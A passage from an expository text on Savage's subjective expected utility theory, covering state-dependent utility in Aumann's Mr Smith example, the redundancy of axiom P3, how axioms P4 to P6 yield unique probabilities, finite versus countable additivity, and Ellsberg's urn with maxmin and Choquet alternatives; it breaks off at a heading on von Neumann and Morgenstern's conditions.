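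The reply also weakens the connection between preference and choice, because nobody can offer a choice between two impossible acts. We can still ask what the person would choose. But if people rank acts by considering how likely the states are and how good the consequences are, as Gaifman and Liu think, the person's answer about the miraculous omelet comes from the value they already place on omelets. The theory was supposed to derive that value from preferences. This matters less to someone checking their own decisions, who only needs consistent answers, than to someone trying to discover another person's beliefs.

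Gaifman and Liu's own solution rebuilds the theory with just two constant acts, one better than the other. Two are enough to derive probabilities, as the next section explains. Utilities can then be derived by comparing other acts with bets on the two constant consequences.

Suppose the constant acts are getting $100 but no breakfast, with utility 1, and getting neither, with utility 0. You think the sixth egg is good with probability 0.9. Another act gives you a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and neither money nor breakfast if it is rotten. If you are indifferent between this act and a 0.54 chance of the $100, its expected utility is 0.54. All of this comes from the omelet, which you get with probability 0.9, so the omelet's utility is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. You can therefore find its utility without imagining a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

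The method works for any consequence that some act yields in a non-null event. Gaifman and Liu prove their result only for acts with finitely many possible consequences, but they argue that this covers every decision people face. Their solution seems worth this limitation because it greatly reduces the number of impossible acts, though a person must still be able to combine parts of different acts freely.

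Other theories avoid constant acts. In Ramsey's system, values ultimately belong to states of the world, so nobody has to imagine a consequence from one state occurring in another. Jeffrey later developed this approach more systematically, though Gaifman and Liu think his theory has serious problems of its own.

Even two constant acts raise the question of whether a consequence has the same value in every state. The calculation relied on $100 being worth as much to you if the egg is rotten as if it is good. That is plausible for eggs, but in other cases the value of a consequence can depend on the state.

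### Mr Smith's bets

Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* in a volume of essays by the economist Jacques Drèze. Its example has become famous among decision theorists, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) works through several versions.

Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two results are equally likely, but would enjoy money only half as much without her. If winning $100 has utility 100 when she lives, it has utility 50 when she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she lives then has an expected utility of 50, and one that pays $100 if she dies has an expected utility of 25, so he prefers to bet that she will live. Someone who infers his beliefs from his bets by Savage's method will conclude that he thinks her survival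 twice as likely as her death, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

Mr Smith violates none of Savage's axioms. He prefers more money to less whether his wife lives or dies, so P3 holds. His bets are also consistent with one another, but the probabilities inferred from them don't match his beliefs.

Savage replied that the consequences needed a better description, one that says whether Mr Smith wins $100 and has his wife or wins $100 and has lost her. He knew that this way of talking could sound grotesque, and wrote that he would not mind being hanged as long as it did no damage to his health or reputation.

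Baccelli thinks the drawbacks of this reply outweigh its benefits. It brings back the impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr Smith $100 and a living wife in the state where the operation kills her. It also rules out by definition that the value of something could depend on the state, though economists who study insurance routinely assume that it can. They usually let the value of money depend on a person's health, which is no problem for them because they are not trying to find out what the person believes.

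### The same choices from different beliefs

The difficulty is a general one, and we can see it by comparing two husbands. Let U be a utility function for money.

| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| First husband's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First husband's utility | U | U |
| Second husband's probability | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Second husband's utility | 2U/3 | 2U |

The second husband is more hopeful, but extra money would matter three times as much to him if she died, perhaps because he would have to raise their children alone. Consider an act that pays *x* dollars if she lives and *y* dollars if she dies. Its expected utility for the first husband is

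½ U(*x*) + ½ U(*y*).

For the second it is

¾ · ⅔ U(*x*) + ¼ · 2U(*y*) = ½ U(*x*) + ½ U(*y*).

The two husbands rank every such act in the same way, so we cannot tell them apart by the bets they would take. A husband who gives her any probability *q* of survival between 0 and 1 would also rank the acts this way if his utility were U/(2*q*) when she lives and U/(2(1 − *q*)) when she dies. With *q* = 0.99, money matters 99 times as much to him if she dies as if she lives.

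Savage's theorem gives both husbands a probability of 1/2. Its claim that no other probability fits their preferences holds only if the same utility function applies in every state, which the axioms do not establish. P3 requires only that the order of consequences stay the same, and both husbands satisfy it because they always prefer more money to less. The assumption that the differences between consequences also matter equally in every state is a convention for describing preferences.

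In the extreme case, Mr Smith would care about nothing after his wife's death. He is then indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what he gets if she dies. This makes her death a null event, and Savage's theorem gives it a probability of 0, even if Mr Smith thinks she is as likely to die as to survive. An event may therefore be null because the person doesn't care which consequence they get if it happens, although Savage described a null event as one the person treats as virtually impossible.

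The convention does no harm if we only want to predict which bets people will accept. But suppose Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. She needs to know whether he thinks her chance is 1/2 or 3/4, and she can't learn this from his bets.

Savage's fuller descriptions of consequences do not remove this dependence on imaginary acts. If every consequence includes whether the wife lives, no act that could really occur yields the same consequence in both states. The two husbands rank the real acts identically, so to single out one probability we would have to ask how they rank acts that give them a living wife in the state where she dies. Savage could make equal value in every state part of the definition of a consequence, but he would then have to ask Mr Smith to rank impossible acts to find out how likely Mr Smith thinks his wife is to survive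 the operation.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used an example about two currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) to show that the choice of what to treat as constant matters even in ordinary cases. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow. You think the two rates are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth the same to you at either rate. If we take dollars as the consequences, your bets reveal a probability of 1/2 for each rate.

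We get different probabilities if we take yen as the consequences instead. A prize of 200 yen is worth two dollars at the first rate and one dollar at the second, so you value a bet of 200 yen on the first rate twice as much as the same bet on the second. Treating the value of yen as constant therefore gives the first rate a probability of 2/3. The same preferences satisfy Savage's axioms under either description. Dollars and yen cannot both keep the same value when the exchange rate changes, and we cannot tell from your bets alone which one does.

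### Ways to separate belief from value

Drèze responded by studying people who can influence which state occurs. This usually makes beliefs harder to measure. An archer who stands to win $100 by missing a target may miss on purpose, so we can't infer from the bets he accepts how good he thinks he is. But influence gives us information that bets don't. If Mr Smith could pay for a better surgeon, the amount he would pay for a slightly higher chance of success would help show how much better he considers life with his wife than life without her.

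Baccelli points out that this does not help when the person has no influence. If Mr Smith cannot affect the result of the operation, we still have only his bets to go on.

Karni and David Schmeidler instead asked people to compare imaginary lotteries that specify both the state and the prize. Suppose we tell the second husband to imagine that his wife's chance of living is 1/2, whatever he really thinks. He would rather receive the $100 if she dies than if she lives, because it would matter three times as much to him then. He becomes indifferent when the imagined chance of her living is 3/4. Since he is also indifferent between the corresponding real bets, 3/4 must be his own probability. The first husband is indifferent at 1/2, so these comparisons distinguish the two men. Schervish and colleagues proved a similar theorem, in which an extra random experiment determines both the state and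 the prize.

This method needs no prize with the same value in every state. But Karni and Schmeidler's theorem also uses comparisons between lotteries with different chances of survival. Nobody could face such a choice, because a person acts on one set of beliefs at a time. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Even then, if a husband would care about nothing after his wife's death, his preferences cannot reveal the exact probability he assigns to it. His answers can still show that he is indifferent because of grief and not because he thinks her death impossible.

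In another paper, *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler stay within Savage's framework and accept that several probabilities fit the same preferences. They offer an economic reason for choosing one of them.

Mrs Smith could more simply ask her husband what he thinks. Savage distrusted such questions because he wanted beliefs to be observable in behaviour. But the two husbands always bet the same way, so in their case asking them seems more useful than watching them bet.

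### Whether P3 is needed

For more than 60 years, textbooks presented P3 as a separate assumption. Then Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that it follows from the other axioms. He misstated P5 and P6, but Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to “Savage's P3 is Redundant”*, explain that the proof needs neither. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of the other six axioms follows from the rest, so P3 is the only one Savage could have left out.

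Much of the argument depends on P7, an axiom Savage added to handle acts with infinitely many consequences. It implies that an act *f* is at least as good as an act *g* if, for every consequence of *g*, *f* is at least as good as getting that consequence for certain.

To see how this bears on P3, suppose you prefer *x* to *y*, but prefer *y* to *x* given B. Let *h* be the act that yields *y* in B and *x* otherwise. By P2, you prefer *h* to getting *x* for certain, since the two differ only in B. But getting *x* for certain is at least as good as getting either of *h*'s consequences for certain, so by P7 it is at least as good as *h*. This contradicts your preference for *h*, so B cannot reverse your preference between *x* and *y*. The case where B reduces a preference to indifference takes a few more steps and also uses P4, an axiom about bets.

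Another of Baccelli's examples illustrates the argument. A husband thinks his wife has a 2/3 probability of living. If she dies, he will give up worldly things and consider money a burden, so *x* dollars have utility *x* if she lives and −*x* if she dies.

| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| $60 for certain | ⅔ × 60 − ⅓ × 60 = 20 |
| $30 for certain | ⅔ × 30 − ⅓ × 30 = 10 |
| $60 if she lives, $30 if she dies | ⅔ × 60 − ⅓ × 30 = 30 |

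He prefers $60 to $30 overall, but $30 to $60 given her death, so he violates P3. Baccelli, writing before Hartmann's discovery, says that he violates no other axiom. The table shows that he also violates P7, because he prefers the third act to $60 for certain, even though he finds $60 for certain at least as good as getting either of that act's consequences for certain.

Hartmann's result shortens the list of axioms but doesn't make the theory less demanding, because anyone who satisfies the other six must also satisfy P3. A person who thinks it reasonable to violate P3 must therefore reject one of the others too. The result also depends on P7, which many presentations omit because they cover only acts with finitely many consequences. In those versions, P3 is still needed to rule out this husband's preferences. Dropping P3 also doesn't remove the need for constant acts, which P4 and P7 both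 use to compare consequences, and the two husbands still make the same bets despite having different beliefs.

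## From preferences to probabilities

Money was worth less to Mr Smith in one state than in the other, so his bets did not reveal his beliefs. When a prize has the same value in every state, bets can at least show which of two events a person considers more probable. Savage's next three axioms turn such comparisons into numbers.

### Staking a dollar on an egg

Savage imagines a person who has taken two eggs out of the icebox, one brown and one white. To find out which egg the person thinks is more likely to be good, we ask them to name one and promise a dollar if that egg is good. Whatever happens, we also exchange both eggs for two that are certainly good, so the person has no other stake in them. If the person would rather name the brown egg, then in Savage's sense it is more probable to them that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

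This test works only if the answer does not depend on the prize. To bet on an event is to choose an act that yields a prize if the event obtains and something worse if it does not. Savage's fourth axiom, P4, says that the size of the prize does not matter. Let *x* be better than *y*, and let *x*′ be better than *y*′. For any events A and B,

if (*x* if A, otherwise *y*) ≼ (*x* if B, otherwise *y*), then (*x*′ if A, otherwise *y*′) ≼ (*x*′ if B, otherwise *y*′).

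A person who names the brown egg for a dollar should therefore name it for a penny. Savage noticed that someone might not bother to think carefully about a penny, and might change their answer when the prize rose to a dollar. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no time or effort, though he knew this was far from true. He could instead have treated thinking as another act the person has to decide on, but he suspected this would lead to an endless regress.

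P4 can also fail because the value of a prize depends on the state. Suppose you think the probability of rain is 0.3. If the prize is $10, you would rather bet on dry weather than on rain. But if the prize is an umbrella, which has utility 10 for you in the rain and 1 in dry weather, a bet on rain has expected utility 3 and a bet on dry weather only 0.7. You would therefore seem to think dry weather more probable when the prize is money, and rain more probable when it is an umbrella. Savage could reply, as he did about the bathing suit, that owning an umbrella is not a consequence in his sense. Mr Smith's problem does not show up as a violation of P4, because his wife's death reduces the value of every sum of money in the same proportion.

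Under the fifth axiom, P5, the person prefers at least one consequence to another. Otherwise there would be no prize to stake. Savage thought a situation without any worthwhile prize would be too trivial to study.

### Ordering events

We can now define a relation between events. A is not more probable than B, written A ≤ B, if the person does not prefer betting on A to betting on B. If A ≤ B but not B ≤ A, then B is more probable, written A < B. Savage calls such a relation a qualitative probability if it has three properties:

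1. It is complete and transitive.
2. If D shares no states with A or B, then A ≤ B if and only if (A or D) ≤ (B or D).
3. The impossible event, which contains no states, is not more probable than any event, and it is less probable than the event that contains every state.

Savage leaves the proof to the reader. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) gives the proof and shows where each axiom is needed. Completeness and transitivity come from P1. P5 supplies a prize for comparing the events, and P4 extends the comparison to every other prize.

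The second property comes from P2. Suppose you would rather bet a dollar on horse 1 than on horse 2. Both bets pay nothing if horse 3 wins. Now suppose both bets also pay a dollar if horse 3 wins. By P2 your preference stays the same, so you would rather bet on "horse 1 or horse 3" than on "horse 2 or horse 3". Savage describes the payment for horse 3 as a consolation prize, which should not affect your guess.

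The third property comes from P3 and P5. Betting on the impossible event gives you the worse consequence for certain. By P3, getting the better consequence instead if some event occurs cannot make you worse off. By P5, there is a prize you would rather have for certain than not at all.

Other familiar rules follow. If B contains every state in A and perhaps some more, then A ≤ B. This is because the impossible event is no more probable than the extra states, and we can add A to both sides. It also follows that if A ≤ B, then "not B" ≤ "not A".

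### Why an ordering is not yet a number

If you think the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, your probability that it is good could be 0.51 or 0.99. Your ranking of the two events is the same either way, so it does not determine the probability.

There may also be no number at all that fits. De Finetti asked whether every ordering with these properties agrees with some probability, and in 1954 Savage still described this as an open question for finitely many states. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg answered it with an ordering of the 32 events in a world with five states. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list the four comparisons that cause the trouble. If the states are the victories of five horses, the person considers

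- "1 or 3" more probable than "2, 4 or 5"
- "2 or 4" more probable than "1 or 5"
- "2 or 5" more probable than "3 or 4"
- "4 or 5" more probable than "2".

Write *p*₁ for the probability that horse 1 wins, and so on. If these probabilities exist, then

*p*₁ + *p*₃ > *p*₂ + *p*₄ + *p*₅

*p*₂ + *p*₄ > *p*₁ + *p*₅

*p*₂ + *p*₅ > *p*₃ + *p*₄

*p*₄ + *p*₅ > *p*₂.

Adding the four left-hand sides gives *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + *p*₃ + 2*p*₄ + 2*p*₅. The right-hand sides have the same sum, so the total would have to be greater than itself. No probabilities fit all four comparisons, although for any three of them, some probabilities fit. The person's complete ordering nevertheless has all three properties of a qualitative probability. Conder and Slinko add that this cannot happen with fewer than five states.

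So P1 to P5 do not guarantee that a probability exists, or that it is unique if it does. Savage needed another axiom to guarantee both.

### P6 and the coin

De Finetti had assumed that the set of all states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. This would be true if the world contained a coin that the person firmly believed to be fair, because all sequences of a given length would then be equally probable. Savage thought people might object that such an assumption was made up for the purpose. He proposed another one that is logically stronger but, in his opinion, easier to accept:

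If event B is less probable than event C, the states can be divided into finitely many events such that B combined with any one of them is still less probable than C.

The coin that justifies this assumption does not have to be fair. Suppose you would rather bet on C than on B. You choose a coin and toss it many times. With enough tosses, every particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that you would still rather bet on C than on "B or this sequence".

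For example, suppose B has probability 0.49, C has probability 0.50, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The most probable sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, which has probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Adding any single sequence to B therefore raises its probability to at most about 0.496, which is still less than C's 0.50.

Axiom P6 extends this idea from bets to all acts. Suppose a person prefers *h* to *g*, and let *x* be any consequence. Then we can divide the states into finitely many events such that the person still prefers *h* to *g* after we change either act to yield *x* in any one of those events.

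Savage considered P6 acceptable for the same reason as the assumption about events. But P6 is a stronger assumption, because *x* can be much worse than losing a bet. Let *g* be getting nothing, *h* be getting a dollar, and *x* be death. P6 implies that you would accept some small enough chance of death in exchange for a dollar. The chance of any particular sequence of 40 fair coin tosses is less than one in a trillion, and many people probably take greater risks when they cross a road to save a dollar. Still, someone who refused to accept any chance of death for a dollar would violate P6, and would not obviously be inconsistent.

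### Why the world must be infinite

P6 cannot hold if there are only finitely many states. Some of the states are not null, and we can let *s* be the least probable of these, or one tied for least probable. Since the impossible event is less probable than *s*, P6 would require that the states can be divided into events that are each less probable than *s*. But at least one of these events must contain a state that is not null, which makes that event at least as probable as *s*.

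The omelet problem, with two states, therefore violates P6, and so does the dozen-egg problem, with 4,096 states. Adding ten coin tosses to the omelet problem gives 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states, which is still finite. To satisfy P6, the description of the world has to include something that can be divided without limit, such as an endless sequence of tosses. Other theorems, discussed in the next section, cover finitely many states by making different assumptions.

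P6 also makes each individual state null. The axioms imply that any event can be split into two equally probable parts, and a single state can only be split into itself and the empty event, so its probability must be zero. The expected utility formula in the first section, which sums over individual states, must therefore be changed to sum over events, with the act yielding the same consequence throughout each event.

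The mathematician Bernard Koopman held that a logically possible event must be more probable than an impossible one. If a marksman fires at a wall, an ideal point on the bullet might hit an ideal line on the wall, even though this has a probability of zero. Savage, who called the matter "hair splitting", did not think a person would definitely rather stake a prize on hitting the line than on an event that cannot happen. If we replace the point with a small dot and the line with a narrow band, the event has a positive probability and the disagreement disappears.

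### Counting cells

Savage's construction measures probability much as a ruler with ever finer marks measures length. The marks come from dividing the states into equally probable events, which we call cells.

Savage first divides an event in half. He starts by splitting it into two piles of states and a remainder, so that each pile together with the remainder is at least as probable as the other pile. He then moves parts of the remainder into the piles, keeping this condition true, until the remainder is less probable than any event that is not null. The two piles are then equally probable. Dividing each pile in the same way gives four cells, then eight, and so on.

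The second step is to compare an event B with these cells. Suppose there are eight, and B is at least as probable as five of them together but less probable than six. Then B must have a probability of at least 5/8 and less than 6/8. With 2ⁿ cells, let *k* be the largest number of cells that B is at least as probable as. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, any probability that agrees with the person's ordering must satisfy

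*k*/2ⁿ ≤ P(B) < (*k* + 1)/2ⁿ.

The third step is to keep halving the cells.

| Number of equal cells | B is at least as probable as | B is less probable than | P(B) is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 cells | 6 cells | 0.6250 and 0.7500 |
| 16 | 11 cells | 12 cells | 0.6875 and 0.7500 |
| 64 | 44 cells | 45 cells | 0.6875 and 0.7031 |
| 256 | 179 cells | 180 cells | 0.6992 and 0.7031 |
| 1,024 | 717 cells | 718 cells | 0.7002 and 0.7012 |

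An event that is at least as probable as 5 cells out of 8 is also at least as probable as 10 out of 16, so the fraction *k*/2ⁿ never falls as the cells get smaller. It also never exceeds 1, so it approaches a limit, which is P(B). The gap between the bounds shrinks to zero, so P(B) is the only number that satisfies them all.

Savage's own proof begins with divisions he calls almost uniform, whose cells need not be exactly equal in probability. A division into *n* cells is almost uniform if no *r* of the cells are together more probable than any *r* + 1 of them. With such cells the bounds are a little wider, from (*k* − 1)/*n* to (*k* + 2)/*n*. For 717 cells out of 1,024, they are about 0.6992 and 0.7021. These bounds also converge to a single number as *n* grows.

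We still have to show that the numbers add up like probabilities. Suppose B and C share no states. With eight equal cells, let B be at least as probable as five cells but less probable than six, and let C be at least as probable as one cell but less probable than two. Then "B or C" is at least as probable as six cells and less probable than eight, so its count is either six or seven. The separate counts add up to six, so their sum differs from the count for "B or C" by at most one cell. With 1,024 cells, a difference of one cell is less than 0.001, and it shrinks to zero as the number of cells grows. Therefore P(B or C) = P(B) + P(C).

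P6 also ensures that an event the person considers more probable gets a strictly higher number. Savage has now shown that anyone who satisfies P1 to P6 has exactly one probability that agrees with their comparisons between events.

In principle, ten questions are enough to reach the last row of the table. We could offer a choice between a dollar on B and a dollar on four of the eight cells, and each answer would halve the range containing the number. In practice, few people could say whether they would rather bet on the sixth egg being good or on 717 out of 1,024 sequences of tosses. Savage acknowledged that we feel surer of some of our probabilities than of others, and that his theory does not capture this difference. He knew of no other theory that made the idea less vague.

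### Adding infinitely many events

Savage's probabilities are finitely additive. If finitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them obtains is the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematical work on probability also assumes countable additivity, which extends the rule to an infinite list of events:

P(B₁ or B₂ or B₃ or …) = P(B₁) + P(B₂) + P(B₃) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this stronger rule controversial. Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms, remarked that he was arbitrarily limiting himself to models that satisfy it.

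Finite additivity allows a lottery that picks a positive whole number, with no number more probable than any other, but countable additivity does not. If every number had the same positive probability, enough of them together would have a probability above 1, so each number must have probability 0. Under countable additivity, the probability that some number comes up would then be 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, though it should be 1. Under finite additivity, the set of even numbers can still have probability 1/2.

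Savage found countable additivity convenient but did not make it an axiom. He wanted to include only rules whose violation deserved to be called inconsistent or unreasonable, and he knew of no argument that countable additivity was such a rule. He observed that many people find problems like the whole-number lottery quite natural. He preferred to assume countable additivity only for theorems that need it.

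We could try to argue for countable additivity by showing that violating it leads to a sure loss, as Ramsey and de Finetti did for the ordinary laws of probability. If a lottery draws one whole number and you think each number has probability 0, you should be willing to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if a particular number comes up. If you give away one ticket for every number, you will certainly lose a dollar. But you would have to give away infinitely many tickets, and no finite number of them guarantees a loss, so this argument is less convincing than the original one.

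The philosopher Kevin Kelly, following de Finetti, objects that countable additivity builds in a bias about the future. Suppose you think a scientific law might be false, and that its first exception could come in any future year. Under countable additivity, there must be some year by which you are 99 percent sure the exception will have appeared, if it ever does. You therefore cannot spread your uncertainty evenly over all future years.

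Savage's choice of finite additivity also fits his decision to give every set of states a probability. *Finite Additivity versus Countable Additivity* (Bingham, 2010) discusses the underlying mathematical problem. Suppose a point lands at random between 0 and 1, so that the probability of an interval is its length. As Savage noted, no countably additive probability can be defined for every set of points and also give sets of the same size and shape the same probability, but some finitely additive ones can. In three dimensions, even finite additivity is not enough. Savage therefore thought it might have been slightly better to leave out the most bizarre sets, though this would have complicated his explanations.

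### Ellsberg's urn

The construction depends on the person having a consistent ordering of events. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets that seem to show that many people don't have one.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between the two bets in the last two rows.

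| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

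No probabilities fit these choices. If you prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, then P(red) > P(black). If you prefer the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow", then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

so P(black) > P(red). Your attitude to money makes no difference, because every bet has the same two possible outcomes.

The choices also break P2, the rule from the third-horse example that an outcome shared by two bets shouldn't affect which one you prefer. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If we change that shared payoff to $100, we get the other two bets, so under P2 anyone who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

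People can prefer either colour without violating the theory. Someone who suspects there are fewer than 30 black balls should choose red and then "red or yellow", while someone who suspects there are more should choose black and then "black or yellow". A person who sees no reason to expect more of one colour than the other can give each colour a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent in both choices.

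Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argues that the common choices are deliberate and orderly, although nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from them. He calls the situations in which people choose this way ambiguous. He suggests that people in these situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they do not expect the worst.

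Ellsberg tried his problems on some of the leading theorists. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did not violate the axioms. Howard Raiffa, a statistician, tended to violate them but felt guilty about it. The economist Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Savage also violated them and kept to his choices after thinking them over, although he had changed his mind about Allais's problem. If the test of an axiom is how a person reacts on noticing a violation, this is some evidence against P2.

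### How common the Ellsberg choices are

In 2015, Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed 39 experiments on problems like Ellsberg's. On average, the experimenters classified slightly more than half of their subjects as averse to ambiguity.

Other experiments have found much less ambiguity aversion. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) let people choose which events to bet on. A large majority were neutral towards ambiguity, many others made choices that fitted no consistent attitude, and only a few consistently avoided or sought ambiguity. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white. They looked for the point at which people became indifferent between risky and ambiguous bets, and concluded that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

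People may avoid ambiguous bets out of suspicion. If you must bet on black, you may fear that the experimenter has put few black balls in the urn to save money. Letting people choose their own colour makes this fear less reasonable. But suspicion about a fixed urn does not explain Ellsberg's pattern. If there are few black balls, there are many yellow ones, and you should bet on "red or yellow" in the second choice. Suspicion would explain both choices only if you believed that the contents of the urn change according to your bet.

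Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann point out that many economic theories assume people always dislike ambiguity. Economists have used this assumption to explain why patients turn down free genetic tests and to argue for rapid cuts in emissions. The mixed experimental results make the assumption look doubtful. A substantial number of people do make Ellsberg's choices, but how many depends heavily on how the researchers set up the bets.

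### Several probabilities at once

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one explanation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). As in Bewley's theory, a person has a set of probabilities instead of one. The person values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set. Unlike Bewley's theory, this always produces a complete ranking. Let winning $100 have utility 1 and winning nothing have utility 0.

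| Bet | Lowest value if black could be 0 to 60 balls | Lowest value if black could be 15 to 45 balls |
|---|---|---|
| On red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On black | 0 | 1/6 |
| On red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| On black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both columns predict Ellsberg's choices. The first seems too cautious, because it gives the bet on black the same value as getting nothing, so the person would give the bet up for a penny. The narrower range avoids this, but the person isn't told that there are at least 15 balls of each colour. The set therefore expresses the person's own beliefs or caution, and two people with the same information can have different sets.

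Schmeidler's other theory, in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), keeps one number for each event but drops the rule that the numbers add up. These numbers form a capacity, which is 0 for the impossible event, 1 for the set of all states, and never falls when we add states to an event. For example, a person might give 1/6 to black, 1/6 to yellow and 2/3 to "black or yellow". The missing 1/3 reflects the ambiguity about the two colours. Choquet expected utility then ranks acts in a way similar to Buchak's formula in the section on the sure-thing principle. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the capacity of the event that the person gets at least that much. A bet with only two outcomes is worth the capacity of the winning event. If red has capacity 1/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/2, the four values match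 those in the last column of the table.

Buchak's theory cannot explain Ellsberg's choices, because it gives each event an ordinary probability before weighing it. In her theory, a person who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must consider red more probable. In Schmeidler's theory, yellow can add more to a bet on black than to a bet on red, because "black or yellow" is unambiguous.

These theories show that the Ellsberg choices follow a mathematical pattern, but this does not make the choices rational. Chu and Halpern prove in *Great Expectations. Part I* that any preferences among acts with finitely many consequences maximise a generalised expected utility, if we can freely choose how to represent beliefs and values and how to combine them. A formula can support a claim about rationality only if the axioms behind it are plausible.

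### The Bayesian reply

Statisticians and economists who follow Savage are called Bayesians. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Cognitive Foundations of Probability* describes the Bayesian position as the view that a person should start with a probability, update it with new information, and maximise expected utility, and that no other decision rule is normatively acceptable. A Bayesian would therefore say that Ellsberg's subjects made a mistake.

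Raiffa tried to show them the mistake by tossing a fair coin. Plan A is to bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Plan B is to bet on black if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails.

| Plan | Ball is red | Ball is black | Ball is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | win on heads | win on tails | win on tails |
| B | win on tails | win on heads | win on tails |

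Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers the bet in Plan A however the coin lands, so by the businessman's reasoning they should prefer Plan A. But both plans give an even chance of $100 whatever colour the ball is, so there seems to be no reason to prefer either.

Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had changed the problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory makes this answer more precise. The two bets in Plan B hedge each other, because a shortage of black balls makes the bet on black less likely to win and the bet on "red or yellow" more likely to win. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow a person to value such a mixture more highly than either bet alone. Such a person can be indifferent between the two plans and still prefer red to black when there is no coin.

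The difficulty returns after the coin lands. Suppose you hold Plan B and can pay a dollar to exchange your bet after the toss. If the coin lands heads, you hold a bet on black and would pay to exchange it for a bet on red. If it lands tails, you would pay to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". Either way, you pay a dollar to move from Plan B to Plan A, although the two plans are equally good. You can avoid this by resolving in advance to refuse the exchange, so the argument again depends on whether a rational person can stick to a plan.

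Savage never published a systematic reply to Ellsberg. In a 1962 letter to de Finetti, he conceded that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. A year later he told the economist William Fellner that the assumptions of his own book might be unsatisfactory, but that he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. Savage died in 1971, and Gilboa and Schmeidler published such a theory in 1989.

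## From preferences to utilities, and the full theorem

The probabilities in the last section came from bets, and a bet has only two consequences. Most acts have more, and many of their consequences fall between the best and the worst. To rank such acts by expected utility, Savage needed a number for each consequence as well as for each event.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already shown how to get such numbers from preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. But the person in Savage's theory ranks acts, so Savage first had to prove that acts can stand in for lotteries.

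### Treating acts as lotteries

Savage proved that the person is indifferent between two acts that yield the same finitely many consequences with the same probabilities, even if different events yield those consequences.

The hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Suppose he thinks the four possible results of two coin tosses are equally probable.

| Act | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
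|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | swim | shower | beer | beer |
| *g* after one exchange | beer | shower | swim | beer |
| *h* | beer | beer | swim | shower |

Both *g* and *h* give him a 1/4 chance of the swim, a 1/4 chance of the shower and a 1/2 chance of the beer. We can turn *g* into *h* with two exchanges. The first exchange moves the swim from "heads, heads" to "tails, heads" and moves a beer the other way. The other two columns stay the same, so by P2 they don't matter. The man is therefore only choosing which of two equally probable results to stake the swim on, so he is indifferent. The second exchange does the same with the shower. By transitivity, he is indifferent between *g* and *h*.

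Savage's proof extends this to events of any size by dealing with one consequence at a time. Suppose *g* and *h* yield the swim with the same probability but in different events. Then the event where only *g* yields it is as probable as the event where only *h* does. Savage divides both events into matching parts of equal probability and exchanges *g*'s consequences between them. Then *g* yields the swim wherever *h* does, except perhaps in a null event, and he moves on to the next consequence. The matching parts exist because P6 implies that every event has parts of every smaller probability.

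This result is the reduction principle, which came up earlier with Allais's lottery tickets. Anyone who accepts the first six axioms has to accept it too.

For Savage, a gamble is the set of all acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities. The prizes in a gamble can be other gambles, as in a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries. We find the overall probabilities by multiplying, so a 0.5 chance of a ticket with a 0.4 chance of a swim is a 0.2 chance of a swim.

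### The conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern

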